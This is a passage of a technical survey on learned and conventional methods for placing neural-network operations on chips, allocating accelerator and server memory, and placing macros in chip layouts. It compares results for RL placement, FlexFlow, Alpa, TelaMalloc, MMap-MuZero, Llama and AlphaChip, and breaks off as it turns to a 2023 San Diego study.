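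The large gains over experts did not reappear in a later test. In *GDP*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2019), who included Goldie and Mirhoseini, reran the hierarchical method on newer P100 GPUs as a baseline for their own. The hierarchical placement was only 2% faster than the expert's for the two-layer translation model (0.376 against 0.384 seconds) and 11% slower for the four-layer model (0.520 against 0.469). For the four-layer model, the hierarchical placement had sped up about threefold since the earlier test and the expert placement nearly eightfold, so something in the older set-up may have slowed the expert placement in particular. The 53.7% is better read as a result for one configuration than as a general measure of the value of learned placement.

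Both of these methods also had to train a new policy for every network. This is a nuisance during research, when people change the network often. Addanki, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *Placeto*, trained a policy that could place networks it had not seen before. It starts from an arbitrary placement, visits each group of operations once and decides whether to move it. To describe a group v, it repeatedly applies the update

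x_v ← g(Σ f(x_u)), summed over the neighbours u of v,

where x_v is a list of numbers that begins with the group's running time, output size and current device. The functions f and g are small neural networks that are the same for every group. After several rounds, x_v also reflects the surrounding part of the graph. The earlier recurrent policies depended on the order in which they read the operations, which is arbitrary. When Addanki and colleagues changed that order for Inception-V3, the recurrent policy's placements were about 30% worse on average, while Placeto's stayed within 5% of the optimised ones.

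The researchers tested how well Placeto transferred to new networks, using three families of 32 networks and training on half of each family. Two of the families came from ENAS, the weight-sharing architecture search, because few suitable networks were publicly available. On unseen members of a family, Placeto did almost as well as a policy trained on each network separately, while a transferred recurrent policy did little better than random placement. When both were trained on a single network, Placeto needed up to 6.1 times fewer trial placements than the recurrent policy. However, it needed nearly twice as many for a translation model on four GPUs. To save time, the researchers trained Placeto on a simulator and then measured the final placements on real GPUs. On four GPUs, its placement of Inception-V3 took 1.13 seconds a step, compared with 1.15 for the expert rule.

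GDP uses one policy for different kinds of network. A graph network describes every operation, and an attention-based network then places them all without a grouping stage. When Zhou and colleagues trained it separately on each of 12 networks, they reported an average gain of 16% over human experts and 9.2% over the hierarchical method, with a search 15 times faster. The 16% should be about 15%, because one row of their results lists a gain of 26.1% where its step times give 11.7%. GDP's placement of the eight-layer translation model was 6% slower than the experts' at first, but matched it once the researchers trained GDP on several networks together. When they left a network out of the training, GDP needed less than a minute of extra training to beat the expert placement in all six cases they tried.

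These gains are useful and took little searching. But every RL test above used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the policies could only move whole operations between devices.

### Planning with a model of the cost

*Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Zaharia and Aiken, 2018) addressed both limits a year before Placeto and GDP. Its system, FlexFlow, can split a single operation among several chips by dividing the training examples, the operation's weights, or a dimension within each example, such as the height of an image. It can also put different operations on different chips, as the RL methods do, and combine all of these approaches. The search space therefore includes data parallelism and device placement as special cases.

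FlexFlow uses a simulator to score so many plans. The simulator times each type of operation once for each input size and reuses the result wherever that operation appears with the same input size. This works because a network with hundreds of operations may have only a few distinct types, and because how long a large matrix multiplication takes hardly depends on the numbers in the matrices. The simulator estimates the time for each transfer by dividing the amount of data by the speed of the link, then builds a timeline for the whole step. Simulating a plan is about a thousand times faster than testing it on the hardware.

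The search is simple and involves no learning. The program randomly picks an operation and a new way to split it, then accepts or rejects the new plan by the rule of simulated annealing, with the temperature held constant. After each change, it recalculates only the affected part of the timeline, which makes the search 2.2 to 6.9 times faster.

Jia and colleagues report that FlexFlow's plans ran up to 2.3 times faster than expert designs. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, FlexFlow's plan was mostly data parallelism and brought little gain. On four K80 GPUs, FlexFlow's plans had 3.4 to 3.8 times the throughput of the placements that Mirhoseini and colleagues had published in 2017 for Inception-V3 and the translation model. The search took 14 to 40 seconds on one machine.

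That comparison shows that a cost model had become good enough to guide a search. In 2017, Mirhoseini and colleagues had argued for measuring every placement because cost models took a lot of work to build and were nearly always inaccurate. They tested a graph-partitioning program that relies on such a model, and its placement of the translation model took more than twice as long per step as the expert's. FlexFlow's simulator was also inexact, with errors of up to 30%, but it ranked the plans for a given network and set of chips in the right order, which is nearly all a search needs. The comparison doesn't show that random search beats RL. Jia and colleagues attributed the faster plans to the larger search space, and an RL policy could in principle search the same space with the same simulator. However, a policy that saves trials is much less useful when the simulator is fast. Neither Placeto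 nor GDP was tested against FlexFlow.

### Pipelines and solvers

Device placement has another weakness, which no policy can remove. If each layer needs the output of the one before, chips that hold different layers have to take turns. Pipeline parallelism reduces the idle time by cutting each batch of examples into microbatches. While the second chip works on the first microbatch, the first chip can start on the next. For B microbatches and stages that take t₁, …, t_S each, the total time is

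T = Σ tᵢ + (B − 1) × max tᵢ.

The first microbatch has to pass through every stage, and after that one microbatch finishes per interval, which is as long as the slowest stage. With eight microbatches and three stages of 4, 4 and 6 ms, the total is 14 + 7 × 6 = 56 ms, ignoring transfer time, compared with 112 ms if only one chip works at a time. Rebalancing the stages to 5, 5 and 4 ms reduces the total to 49 ms.

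Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) built *Alpa*, a planner that combines pipelines with splitting single operations among chips. It treats these as two separate problems because they suit different parts of a cluster. Chips that share an operation exchange a lot of data, so they should sit in the same machine, where links are fast. Pipeline stages exchange much less and can sit in different machines.

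Within a stage, Alpa chooses a way aᵥ of splitting each operation v. It minimises

Σ cost(v, aᵥ) + Σ R(aᵥ, aᵤ),

where the first sum runs over the operations and the second over pairs in which u uses the output of v. R is the time needed to rearrange the data when the two operations are split in different ways. Each aᵥ comes from a short list, so this is an integer linear programme once Alpa has rewritten the pairwise terms, and a standard solver can find the exact minimum. The costs are estimates, mostly the number of bytes to be sent divided by the speed of the link.

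Alpa divides the network into stages using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems it has already solved. It sets a limit on how long the slowest stage can take, then works backwards from the end of the network. At each step, the best division of the remaining operations among the remaining chips is one stage plus the best division of whatever follows. Alpa repeats this for different limits and keeps the plan with the lowest T.

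Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on eight machines with eight V100 GPUs each. For language models like GPT-3, they compared it with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's hand-designed training system, whose settings they tuned by trying the possible combinations. Alpa matched Megatron-LM's speed and was slightly faster in several cases. Alpa's plans closely resembled the best manual ones, and the small gain came from also splitting the weight update among GPUs, which Megatron-LM did not yet support.

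The speedups were larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their sub-networks. Alpa ran these models 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed on two machines and 9.7 times as fast on four. But DeepSpeed's version for these models had no pipeline parallelism and had to send a lot of data over the slow links between machines. Most of the gap therefore came from a missing feature, and engineers could presumably have closed much of it by adding pipelines by hand.

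No manual plan existed for the third test, an image network whose layers vary widely in size. On 32 GPUs, Alpa reached 80% of the throughput that perfect division of the work would give. A simpler version that gave every stage the same number of layers was 1.6 times slower. It matched the full planner on the language models because their layers are all alike.

Choosing a plan had become fast. For a model of 39 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, planning took about 40 minutes, of which the dynamic programming took less than two seconds. Compiling candidate stages and estimating their speed took nearly all the rest. Evaluating candidates is again the slowest step, though 40 minutes is short compared with a training run of several weeks.

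| Method | How it scores a plan | Search time | Most GPUs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL placement, 2017 | Runs it | 12–27 hours | 4 |
| Hierarchical RL, 2018 | Runs it | Up to 3 hours | 8 |
| Placeto, 2019 | Simulator during training | One pass for a new network in a known family | 4 |
| GDP, 2019 | Runs it | Under a minute for a new network, after pre-training | 8 |
| FlexFlow, 2018 | Simulator | 14–40 seconds for 4 GPUs | 64 |
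| Alpa, 2022 | Cost estimates and some timing | About 40 minutes for 64 GPUs | 64 |

### What engineers still decide

Alpa matched Megatron-LM's performance, which helps to explain why engineers could keep dividing large language models by hand. Megatron-LM gives each pipeline stage the same number of layers and treats every layer alike, so engineers only have to set three whole numbers: how many copies of the model to run, how many stages to cut it into, and how many chips share each operation. People designed that scheme, and trying the combinations takes no learning and hardly any search. A planner is more useful when the layers differ or when nobody has yet worked out a scheme.

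A planner still leaves some decisions to people. Alpa's users add one line to their training code, but they must also choose the number of microbatches and the pipeline schedule. Alpa can't handle networks whose array sizes change while they run, and it doesn't optimise the overlap between computation and data transfer. Building it also took expert work, though this was done once for many networks. Its developers wrote about 22,000 lines of code and listed by hand the possible ways to split each basic operation, of which there are fewer than 80.

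Research on learned placement continued alongside the planners. In *A Structure-Aware Framework for Learning Device Placements on Computation Graphs* (2024), Duan, Kanakaris and colleagues again trained an RL policy with execution time as the reward, but let the method choose the number of groups, which the hierarchical version had fixed at 256. Researchers still disagree about how to classify the planners. The literature review *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024) counts FlexFlow among the systems that can spread different layers over different chips, while others exclude it because it doesn't support pipelines.

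There is much less evidence about current practice. Alpa's tests are from 2022 and used 64 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, whereas the largest training runs in 2026 use far more chips, with faster links and much more memory. The tests show that in 2022 a well-tuned human scheme was still about as good as an automatic planner on the most common kind of large model, but they can't establish how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic now divide their models, or how much of the plan comes from a solver. The strongest published results for dividing large models come from cost models and conventional search. None of the six methods in the table uses a language model to write the plan, and none of the RL tests came close to the scale of a large training run.

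## Allocating memory

Once a planner has assigned every operation to a chip, the compiler still has to divide the data between that chip's small, fast memory and its larger, slower one. On Google's TPUv4 the fast memory holds 128 MB, far less than a large network needs. Compilers and servers face three separate problems:

- Buffer packing: where in the fast memory to put each buffer, meaning a stretch of memory that holds one array for a known period.
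- Memory mapping: which arrays to keep in the fast memory, and when to copy them in and out.
- Lifetime grouping: how a server should group objects in its ordinary memory when it doesn't know how long each will last.

Compilers do the packing and mapping before a network runs. Grouping by lifetime applies to any long-running server program, including those that answer requests to AI models.

### Packing buffers

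Suppose a memory has a capacity of 7. A program needs buffers A (size 2), B (3) and C (2) from step 1. A and C end after step 3, while B stays in use until step 6. Buffer D (4) has to be in memory from step 4 to step 6. The total never exceeds 7, but D fits only if the compiler has arranged the first three well:

| Order | Addresses in steps 1–3 | Free space at step 4 | Does D fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
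| A, B, C | A 0–2, B 2–5, C 5–7 | 0–2 and 5–7 | No, there are two gaps of 2 |
| B, A, C | B 0–3, A 3–5, C 5–7 | 3–7 | Yes, there is one gap of 4 |

In general, the compiler chooses an address pᵢ for each buffer i of size sᵢ, so that pᵢ + sᵢ ≤ M, where M is the capacity. For any two buffers i and j that are in use at the same time, it also needs

pᵢ + sᵢ ≤ pⱼ or pⱼ + sⱼ ≤ pᵢ,

which means that one lies entirely below the other.

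Compilers have usually handled this with either a quick rule or a general solver. One common rule starts with the buffers in use when memory demand is highest and puts each at the next free address. The rule is fast but can't undo a bad choice. An integer programming solver, the type of program Alpa uses to split operations, considers all the buffers together and can handle harder cases, but it is often too slow. Speed matters because Google's Pixel 6 phone compiles networks on the device, and XLA repacks the TPUv4's fast memory many times in a single compilation.

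Maas, Beaugnon and colleagues (2023) combined rules with a solver in *TelaMalloc*. Their program places one buffer at a time:

1. Hand-written rules propose candidates for the next buffer: the one with the longest lifetime, then the largest, then the one with the largest product of size and lifetime.
2. The solver finds the lowest address where the chosen buffer can go.
3. The program adds this placement to the solver, which checks whether it has made the problem unsolvable.
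4. If it has, the program takes the placement back and tries the next candidate. When the candidates run out, it jumps further back, using the solver's list of the placements that conflict.

Suppose the program in the example has put A at address 0 and B at address 2. D needs four addresses in a row, and B leaves only two on either side, so the solver can reject the layout before the program reaches C. If the program then places C before B, the order A, C, B leaves a gap of four addresses. The longest-lifetime rule would have avoided the mistake by placing B first.

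The program uses a learned model only for long jumps back, because running it at every step would have taken too long and most networks would not have benefited. The model, made of decision trees, scores the points the program could return to, taking about 2 microseconds for each. The researchers trained it offline to imitate the choices that led to solutions found by integer programming. They froze it before release because a shipped allocator has to behave consistently.

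In its developers' tests, *TelaMalloc* made packing about a hundred times faster for several important networks. On the TPUv4, it improved performance by up to 7% over XLA's best-fit rule. Google ships it in the TPUv4 compiler and in the Pixel 6, where it replaces the integer programming solver that ran only when the quick rule failed. The learned jumps were still research, aimed at the few networks that no existing allocator could handle. The deployment is therefore good evidence for combining rules with a solver, but not for the learned part.

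Better conventional search has also helped with packing. *MiniMalloc* (2023), another Google method, uses a depth-first search that considers only layouts in a standard form, which greatly shrinks the search space. It abandons unpromising partial layouts early.

### Mapping as a game

Packing takes the list of buffers as given. Choosing which arrays go on that list is harder because it means balancing memory space, running time and the capacity of the link between the two memories. XLA makes this choice with hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the choice into a single-player game for RL.

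The player goes through the program's buffers in order and makes one of three moves for each. Copy transfers the array between the slow and fast memories, which occupies the link between them. NoCopy reuses an array that has stayed in the fast memory since its last use, so it takes up space there for longer. Drop leaves the array in the slow memory, which uses neither the link nor fast memory but may slow the operation down. A fixed rule then chooses the lowest free address, so the player doesn't decide where arrays go. Each step would offer about 10^12 choices without these simplified moves, and a long program still allows more than 10^4000 different games with them.

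A copy must not hold up the chip, so it has to take place while the chip works on other instructions. For an array b, the game requires

Σ supply(t) ≥ demand(b), summed over the instructions t that run during the copy,

where demand(b) is the time the copy takes and supply(t) is the time available during instruction t. Suppose a copy takes 6 microseconds and the three instructions before the array's use take 2, 3 and 4. The last two provide 7 microseconds, so the copy can start two instructions ahead. The array then occupies fast memory for that time as well. Only one copy can run at once.

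The obvious reward would be the speed of the finished program. The device-placement tools could time a few training steps for each plan, but here compiling one solution can take tens of minutes, and a game can last more than ten thousand moves. Wang and colleagues therefore used a proxy. Before training, they timed each instruction on a real TPUv4i chip with different combinations of its arrays in fast memory, up to 256 combinations per instruction. The reward for putting array b in fast memory is

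L(B) − L(B ∪ {b}),

where B is the set of the instruction's arrays that are already there and L is the measured running time. Drop earns nothing. The player thus maximises the sum of the time saved on separate instructions.

#### Planning with a learned model

An early move can use up space that a more important array needs thousands of moves later. The player, MMap-MuZero, therefore extends MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans ahead in games such as chess and Go. For each move, it works as follows:

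1. A neural network converts the state of the game into a list of numbers, h. Its inputs include a 128 × 128 picture of the memory over time and details of the current buffer and the next five.
2. The search runs 400 simulations of possible moves. For each simulated move a, a second network predicts the next state and the reward, (h′, r) = f(h, a). A third estimates the total reward still to come and gives a probability to each possible next move.
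3. The simulations first follow those probabilities, then concentrate more and more on moves with a high predicted total.
4. The player picks a move at random, with a probability proportional to how often the simulations tried it. Training then adjusts the third network so that its probabilities match those counts.

The planning relies on predictions of what each move will do, although the actual rules are available. In separate tests, the researchers tried search with the exact rules but no learning, and learning without search. The full system earned higher rewards than either.

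Some games reach a dead end, where the player has no legal move. XLA sometimes lets several buffers share one location, and such a group must be either entirely in fast memory or entirely in slow memory. The player gets stuck if it has put the first buffer of a group in fast memory and later finds no room there for another. Ending the game at that point with a score of zero would teach the player little, because the mistake may have been made thousands of moves earlier.

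The Drop-backup mechanism deals with this by saving a second copy of the game at a safe point, where no remaining buffer belongs to the same group as one already placed. From such a point the player can always finish by dropping everything that remains. When the player reaches a dead end, the program returns to the saved game, drops the whole group that caused it and continues. For example, if two buffers in a group come up at moves 100 and 120, the second doesn't fit, and the last safe point was just before move 100, the program goes back to that point and sends both buffers to slow memory. The player loses some reward but keeps what it earned before the safe point, and the penalty falls near the decision that caused it.

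#### Results against XLA

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 52 programs from XLA's benchmark and eight that use a lot of computing power at Alphabet, Google's parent company. They trained a new player for each program for up to 24 hours, then timed its best solution on one TPUv4i chip. They compared the results with a July 2022 version of XLA on default settings. In the table below, a value of 1 means the same speed as XLA.

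| Method | Average speed | Best | Worst | Programs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMap-MuZero alone | 1.0059 | 1.8787 | 0.4853 | 33 of 60 |
| Better of MMap-MuZero and XLA | 1.0405 | 1.8787 | 1 | 33 of 60 |

With MMap-MuZero alone, programs ran only 0.59% faster on average than with XLA. One recurrent network ran 88% faster, while another took about twice as long. For production, the researchers proposed running both methods and keeping the faster result, which raises the average gain to 4.05% and ensures that no program gets slower. This set-up leaves XLA's existing rules in place and suits programs that run often enough to justify up to a day of training.

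The six programs that improved most account for about two-thirds of the 4.05% average gain. One of them, a version of AlphaTensor, DeepMind's model for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, ran 5.8% faster. The other 27 programs that improved gained about 3% each on average, and 27 gained nothing. The average gives every program equal weight, so it doesn't show how much computing Google would save across its data centres.

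The proxy reward explains much of the spread. For each of the three best and three worst programs, the researchers took ten solutions from training and compared their rewards with their measured running times. A good proxy should give a correlation near −1, since a higher reward should mean a shorter time. The correlation was between −0.96 and −1.00 for the three best programs. For the three worst, it was −0.08, 0.03 and −0.54, so reward was almost unrelated to speed on the two worst.

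Where the proxy worked, the player found strategies that differed from XLA's. On AlexNet, an image classifier, it moved one array in and out of fast memory several times to make room for others between uses, while XLA kept the array there for its whole lifetime. The program ran 17% faster with the learned mapping than with XLA's.

### Intel's evolutionary method

Three years earlier, in *Optimizing Memory Placement Using Evolutionary Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Khadka, Aflalo and colleagues (2020) had measured each valid mapping they tried on the chip itself instead of using a proxy. The chip, Intel's NNP-I, runs trained networks and has three levels of memory: 32 GB of slow memory, 24 MB that is about ten times faster, and 4 MB that is about a hundred times faster. For each layer, the method chooses one level for the weights and one for the output. The language model BERT, which they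 count as having 376 layers, has 3^752, or about 10^358, possible mappings.

The method keeps a population of 20 policies. Most are graph networks that map every layer at once, and the rest are simple tables of probabilities. Evolutionary search improves the population. Meanwhile, an RL algorithm trains another graph network on the record of all trials, and the program regularly copies that network into the population. If a mapping breaks the chip's limits, the compiler corrects it and the policy receives a penalty based on how much data the compiler had to move. If the mapping is valid, the policy receives a reward based on the measured speed.

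Khadka and colleagues compared the full method with its parts and with Intel's own compiler, running each five times. A value of 1 again means the compiler's speed:

| Network | Full method | Evolution alone | RL alone | Layer-by-layer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| BERT | 1.66 | 1.64 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

RL alone performed far worse than the compiler. It still helped evolution on the two image classifiers but added almost nothing on BERT. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their RL player beat an evolutionary search given equal hardware time. On AlphaTensor, with 9,084 buffers, their player's reward was 0.77 and the evolutionary search reached 0.54. The timing of rewards probably explains part of the difference. MMap-MuZero receives a reward after every move, whereas Intel's RL algorithm receives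 a single number for a whole mapping, which makes it hard to identify which of hundreds of choices mattered.

Intel's gains of 28% to 78% are hard to compare with DeepMind's 4% because the two tests used different chips, networks and compilers. Intel tested three networks and DeepMind tested 60, and Intel's compiler may have left more room for improvement. One advantage of Intel's method is that policies trained on one network still beat the compiler on the others without further training, though by less than policies trained for those networks.

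### Grouping objects by lifetime

A C++ server constantly allocates and frees memory for small objects, and it can't move an object after placing it. The operating system hands out memory in pages and can take a page back only when every object on it has been freed. Servers run faster with 2 MB huge pages than with ordinary 4 KB pages because the processor spends less time translating addresses, but a single long-lived object can keep a whole 2 MB page occupied.

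Maas, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based Memory Allocation for C++ Server Workloads*, work out how often this happens. If 99.99% of objects are short-lived, the probability that a page with n objects holds at least one long-lived object is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

With 64-byte objects, the probability is under 1% for an ordinary page, which holds 64 of them, and 96% for a huge page, which holds 32,768. In a simulation of one of Google's image-processing servers, ordinary pages used 1.03 times the memory that the live objects needed, and huge pages used 2.15 times.

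The memory allocator Llama (unrelated to Meta's language models) predicts how long each object will last and puts objects with similar lifetimes together. It bases each prediction on the chain of function calls that led to the memory request. These calls help indicate how the object will be used, and text in a temporary message will probably be released sooner than the same kind of text in a permanent table. Llama splits the function names into word-like pieces, which a small recurrent network processes in order to choose a lifetime class. The classes are up to 10 milliseconds, up to 100 milliseconds and so on by factors of ten, plus one for objects that the program never releases.

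A lookup table of past call chains would soon go out of date. 58% of the chains matched between two versions of the image server a week apart, but only 0.4% matched after five months. The recurrent network was still more than 80% accurate on another version, and about 95% of its predictions were within one class of the correct one.

Llama also tolerates wrong predictions. It fills each huge page with objects of one predicted lifetime class and gives the page a deadline. As space on the page becomes free, Llama reuses it for objects with shorter predicted lifetimes, which should be gone before the original ones. If some of the original objects outlive the deadline, Llama relabels the page with the next longer class, without moving the objects. A wrong prediction wastes memory but can't make the server's output incorrect.

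Maas and colleagues compared Llama with TCMalloc, Google's highly tuned allocator:

| Program | TCMalloc | Llama | Live objects | Cut in wasted memory | Cut in total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image server | 664 MB | 446 MB | 153 MB | 43% | 33% |
| TensorFlow image classifier | 282 MB | 269 MB | 214 MB | 19% | 5% |
| Data-processing pipeline | 1,964 MB | 481 MB | 50 MB | 78% | 76% |
| Redis database | 832 MB | 312 MB | 115 MB | 73% | 63% |

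The paper's headline reductions of 19% to 78% are in wasted memory, the part beyond what live objects need. The only one of the four programs that serves a neural network gained the least, with a 5% reduction in total memory use. Redis shows a limit of the approach, because its users decide how long stored data lasts and this can't be predicted from the program's code.

#### The cost of a prediction

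TCMalloc's fastest path takes 8.3 nanoseconds to reserve and release an object. Llama takes about 145 microseconds, roughly 17,000 times as long, if it has to run its neural network. It therefore stores its predictions and looks them up by a short code based on the calling function, the depth of the call chain and the object's size. Using a stored prediction cuts the time to 49 nanoseconds. On the image server, Llama had a stored prediction for 95% of requests, though stored predictions disagreed with fresh ones in 14% of checks. The predictor takes 56 MB of memory there, less than 2% of the server's peak use.

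Even so, the image server took about 12.5% longer per query with Llama. The data-processing pipeline, which saved the most memory, ran 2.84 times slower. Its 476 threads, running on six processor cores, all had to wait for a single lock in Llama's code. Maas and colleagues blamed such unoptimised parts for most of the slowdown and believed engineers could fix them, but they described Llama as a research prototype that wasn't ready for production.

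Llama's baseline has since improved too. The TCMalloc in the 2020 comparison did not support huge pages. *Beyond malloc efficiency to fleet efficiency* describes Temeraire, a redesign of TCMalloc around huge pages that Google rolled out across its data centres. Its better rules for arranging memory reduced memory lost to fragmentation by 26% and stalls from address translation by 6%. Maas, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning and Lifetime-Based Resource Management for Memory Allocation and Beyond*, argue that earlier C++ allocators are fundamentally limited because they lack information about how long objects will live. They may be right, but Temeraire shows that conventional engineering could still improve an allocator a good deal, and a new test of Llama should use Temeraire as the baseline.

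### Virtual machines and language models

Lifetime prediction can also help a cloud company decide where to put virtual machines, the simulated computers it rents to customers. A physical machine is like the huge page in that the company can free it for maintenance or a large new job only when every virtual machine on it has stopped or moved. If 1% of virtual machines run for months and each physical machine hosts 20, the formula above gives an 18% chance that a given physical machine has at least one of them. Grouping the long-running ones on the same machines would leave more of the others free.

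Prediction time matters less here than in Llama, because starting a virtual machine takes far longer than reserving a small object. A model that needs 145 microseconds would add no noticeable delay. The scheduler can also predict again as a virtual machine ages, because one that has already run for a week is unlikely to belong with those that last an hour. Mistakes do more harm, however, since one wrong placement can tie up a whole computer. Moving a running virtual machine is possible but uses time and network capacity.

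Systems that run language models have a related problem with the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for each piece of text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows as the model writes, and the length of the answer isn't known in advance. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two existing approaches in *ODMA*. Reserving one continuous block for the longest possible answer wastes memory. Dividing the cache into small pages avoids that waste but scatters the reads, which sharply slows low-power LPDDR memory. Accelerators that use LPDDR therefore need another method.

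Tschand and colleagues add that memory policies for language models have to suit both processing the prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and writing the answer, which is limited by memory. They also warn that a policy that adapts to the workload must not make the slowest requests slower, which an improvement in the average can hide. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to write cache replacement policies, the rules for what a cache should discard.

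### Reported use in production

| Tool and developer | Problem | What learning does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMap-MuZero, Google DeepMind | Mapping | Chooses the moves | Tests, with a proposed production set-up |
| Evolutionary RL, Intel | Mapping | Helps evolution choose memory levels | Tests on NNP-I chips |
| TelaMalloc, Google | Packing | Guides long jumps back, in research | Pixel 6 and the TPUv4 compiler |
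| Llama, Google | Lifetime grouping | Predicts lifetimes | Research prototype |
| Temeraire, Google | Arranging objects on huge pages | Nothing | Google's data centres |

Google reports both of the deployments in the table, and both rely mainly on hand-written rules or conventional search. The existing rules are hard to beat because they are fast, predictable and have been tuned for years. A hybrid is easier to justify because the learned method only has to outperform them some of the time. Tschand and colleagues list such hybrids among five design principles that recur in successful systems. With a hybrid, however, engineers have to maintain the old rules as well as the new tool.

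## Placing blocks on a chip

Designers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain hundreds of macros, most of them memory arrays, and hundreds of thousands or even millions of standard cells, the small logic gates and storage elements that do the computing. A netlist specifies which parts need wires between them. Macro placement sets the positions of the macros, and commercial software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires.

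There are 900^133 (about 10^393) ways to place 133 macros on a grid of 900 squares, including those where macros overlap. A poor choice is hard to correct later. Long wires use more power and delay signals. Macros also take up some of the tracks that wires run in, so a bad arrangement can leave too little room for routing.

### How AlphaChip builds a layout

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) compares placement to a game that starts from a blank grid. One game goes as follows:

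1. The program groups standard cells that share many connections into clusters. On Google's public test block, an open-source processor called Ariane, this turns 83,000 cells into 799 clusters.
2. It divides the canvas, the rectangle that the layout has to fit into, into a grid.
3. The policy places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. A graph network describes each part of the netlist to the policy using information from the parts it connects to, much as Placeto did for the operations of a neural network.
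4. Once all the macros are in place, the program positions the clusters by simulating forces. Connected parts attract each other more strongly the further apart they are, and overlapping parts repel each other.
5. The program calculates the cost of the layout, and the policy receives the negative of that cost as its reward.

The policy gets a score only after it places the last macro, so each attempt on Ariane produces one score for 133 choices. Intel's RL algorithm for memory mapping had the same problem.

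As with GDP, the developers can pre-train the policy on other examples, then fine-tune it by training it further on the block that needs a layout. For their main published results, they pre-trained the policy on 20 blocks for 48 hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a policy without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one produced in six.

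### What the proxy cost measures

AlphaChip trains on a proxy cost, which Google released only as a compiled program. At the University of California, San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out the details by reverse engineering:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

- Wirelength is the average half-perimeter wirelength per connection, divided by the canvas's width plus its height. If the canvas is 100 units square, a connection that spans 30 by 10 units contributes 40/200 = 0.2.
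- Density is how full the grid squares are, averaged over the fullest 10%.
- Congestion is the estimated demand for routing tracks in each square, averaged over the worst 5% of values. The estimate assumes simple routes, such as an L shape between two points, and adds the tracks that macros block.

The same team later tested the public version of Ariane that Google had prepared for a 7 nm manufacturing process. Their results appear in Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised March 2026):

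| Placer | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | Estimated total wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.092 | 0.509 | 0.829 | 0.761 | 0.94 m |
| Simulated annealing | 0.081 | 0.525 | 0.814 | 0.750 | 0.80 m |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 0.075 | 0.743 | 0.999 | 0.946 | 0.75 m |
| Human expert | 0.093 | 0.824 | 1.241 | 1.126 | 0.93 m |

AlphaChip's cost is 0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761. The first term, wirelength, makes up only about an eighth of the total, so the cost mostly measures crowding. Annealing had a slightly lower cost, mainly because its wires were shorter. Cadence's placer used 21% less wire than AlphaChip, but its cost was 24% higher because its layout was more crowded.

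The weights of 0.5 are one of several sets in use. The paper that introduced the method gave 0.01 for both density and congestion, and Google's public code uses 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Cheng and colleagues used 0.5 for both on the advice of Google engineers. With weights of 0.01, the layouts in the table would have costs of about 0.105 for AlphaChip, 0.094 for annealing and 0.092 for Cadence's commercial placer, which would then rank first. That comparison wouldn't be fair, because AlphaChip and annealing were minimising the cost with weights of 0.5, but the order clearly depends on weights that people choose. The choice may matter less between AlphaChip and annealing. In 2023, the San Diego team tried all three sets of weights on two older designs, and annealing had the lower cost every time.

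### What Google reported

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. They also reported that it outperformed simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement tool from San Diego that spreads the parts of a chip apart as if they were electric charges.

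Google says it soon used the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (sent for manufacture in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (September 2021) and 25 in the sixth-generation TPU, Trillium (October 2022). Google used seven more in its Axion processor in 2024. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire than the TPU design team's own, by a margin that grew with each generation, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, extended the method for its most advanced chips.

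The most persuasive evidence on Google's side is a May 2020 blind test on 20 TPU blocks, which Goldie and colleagues describe in a footnote. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed which method had made each layout. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Because the judges used final measurements, the test avoids the weaknesses of the proxy cost. But outsiders can't check the result, because Google has not released the blocks or the layouts, and its licences for the commercial tools forbid a public comparison.

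### The dispute

The first detailed challenge came from inside Google. "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 manuscript, argued that simulated annealing does better than AlphaChip when properly implemented. Its version of annealing could move single macros and shuffle several at once, in addition to the swaps, shifts and reflections allowed in the *Nature* paper. It also started from two sensible layouts, one with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the canvas. The tests covered 20 private TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM.

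Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at the company found that its experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee scripts that produced much better RL results than the manuscript reported, good enough to beat its annealing results. Outsiders could test only the public circuits. When the San Diego team did so in 2023, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on all 17 circuits, although AlphaChip had no pre-training in that test.

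Google dismissed one of the manuscript's authors in 2022, and he sued, alleging fraud in the *Nature* research. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the dismissed author had told her he suspected fraud but had no evidence.

#### The 2023 San Diego study

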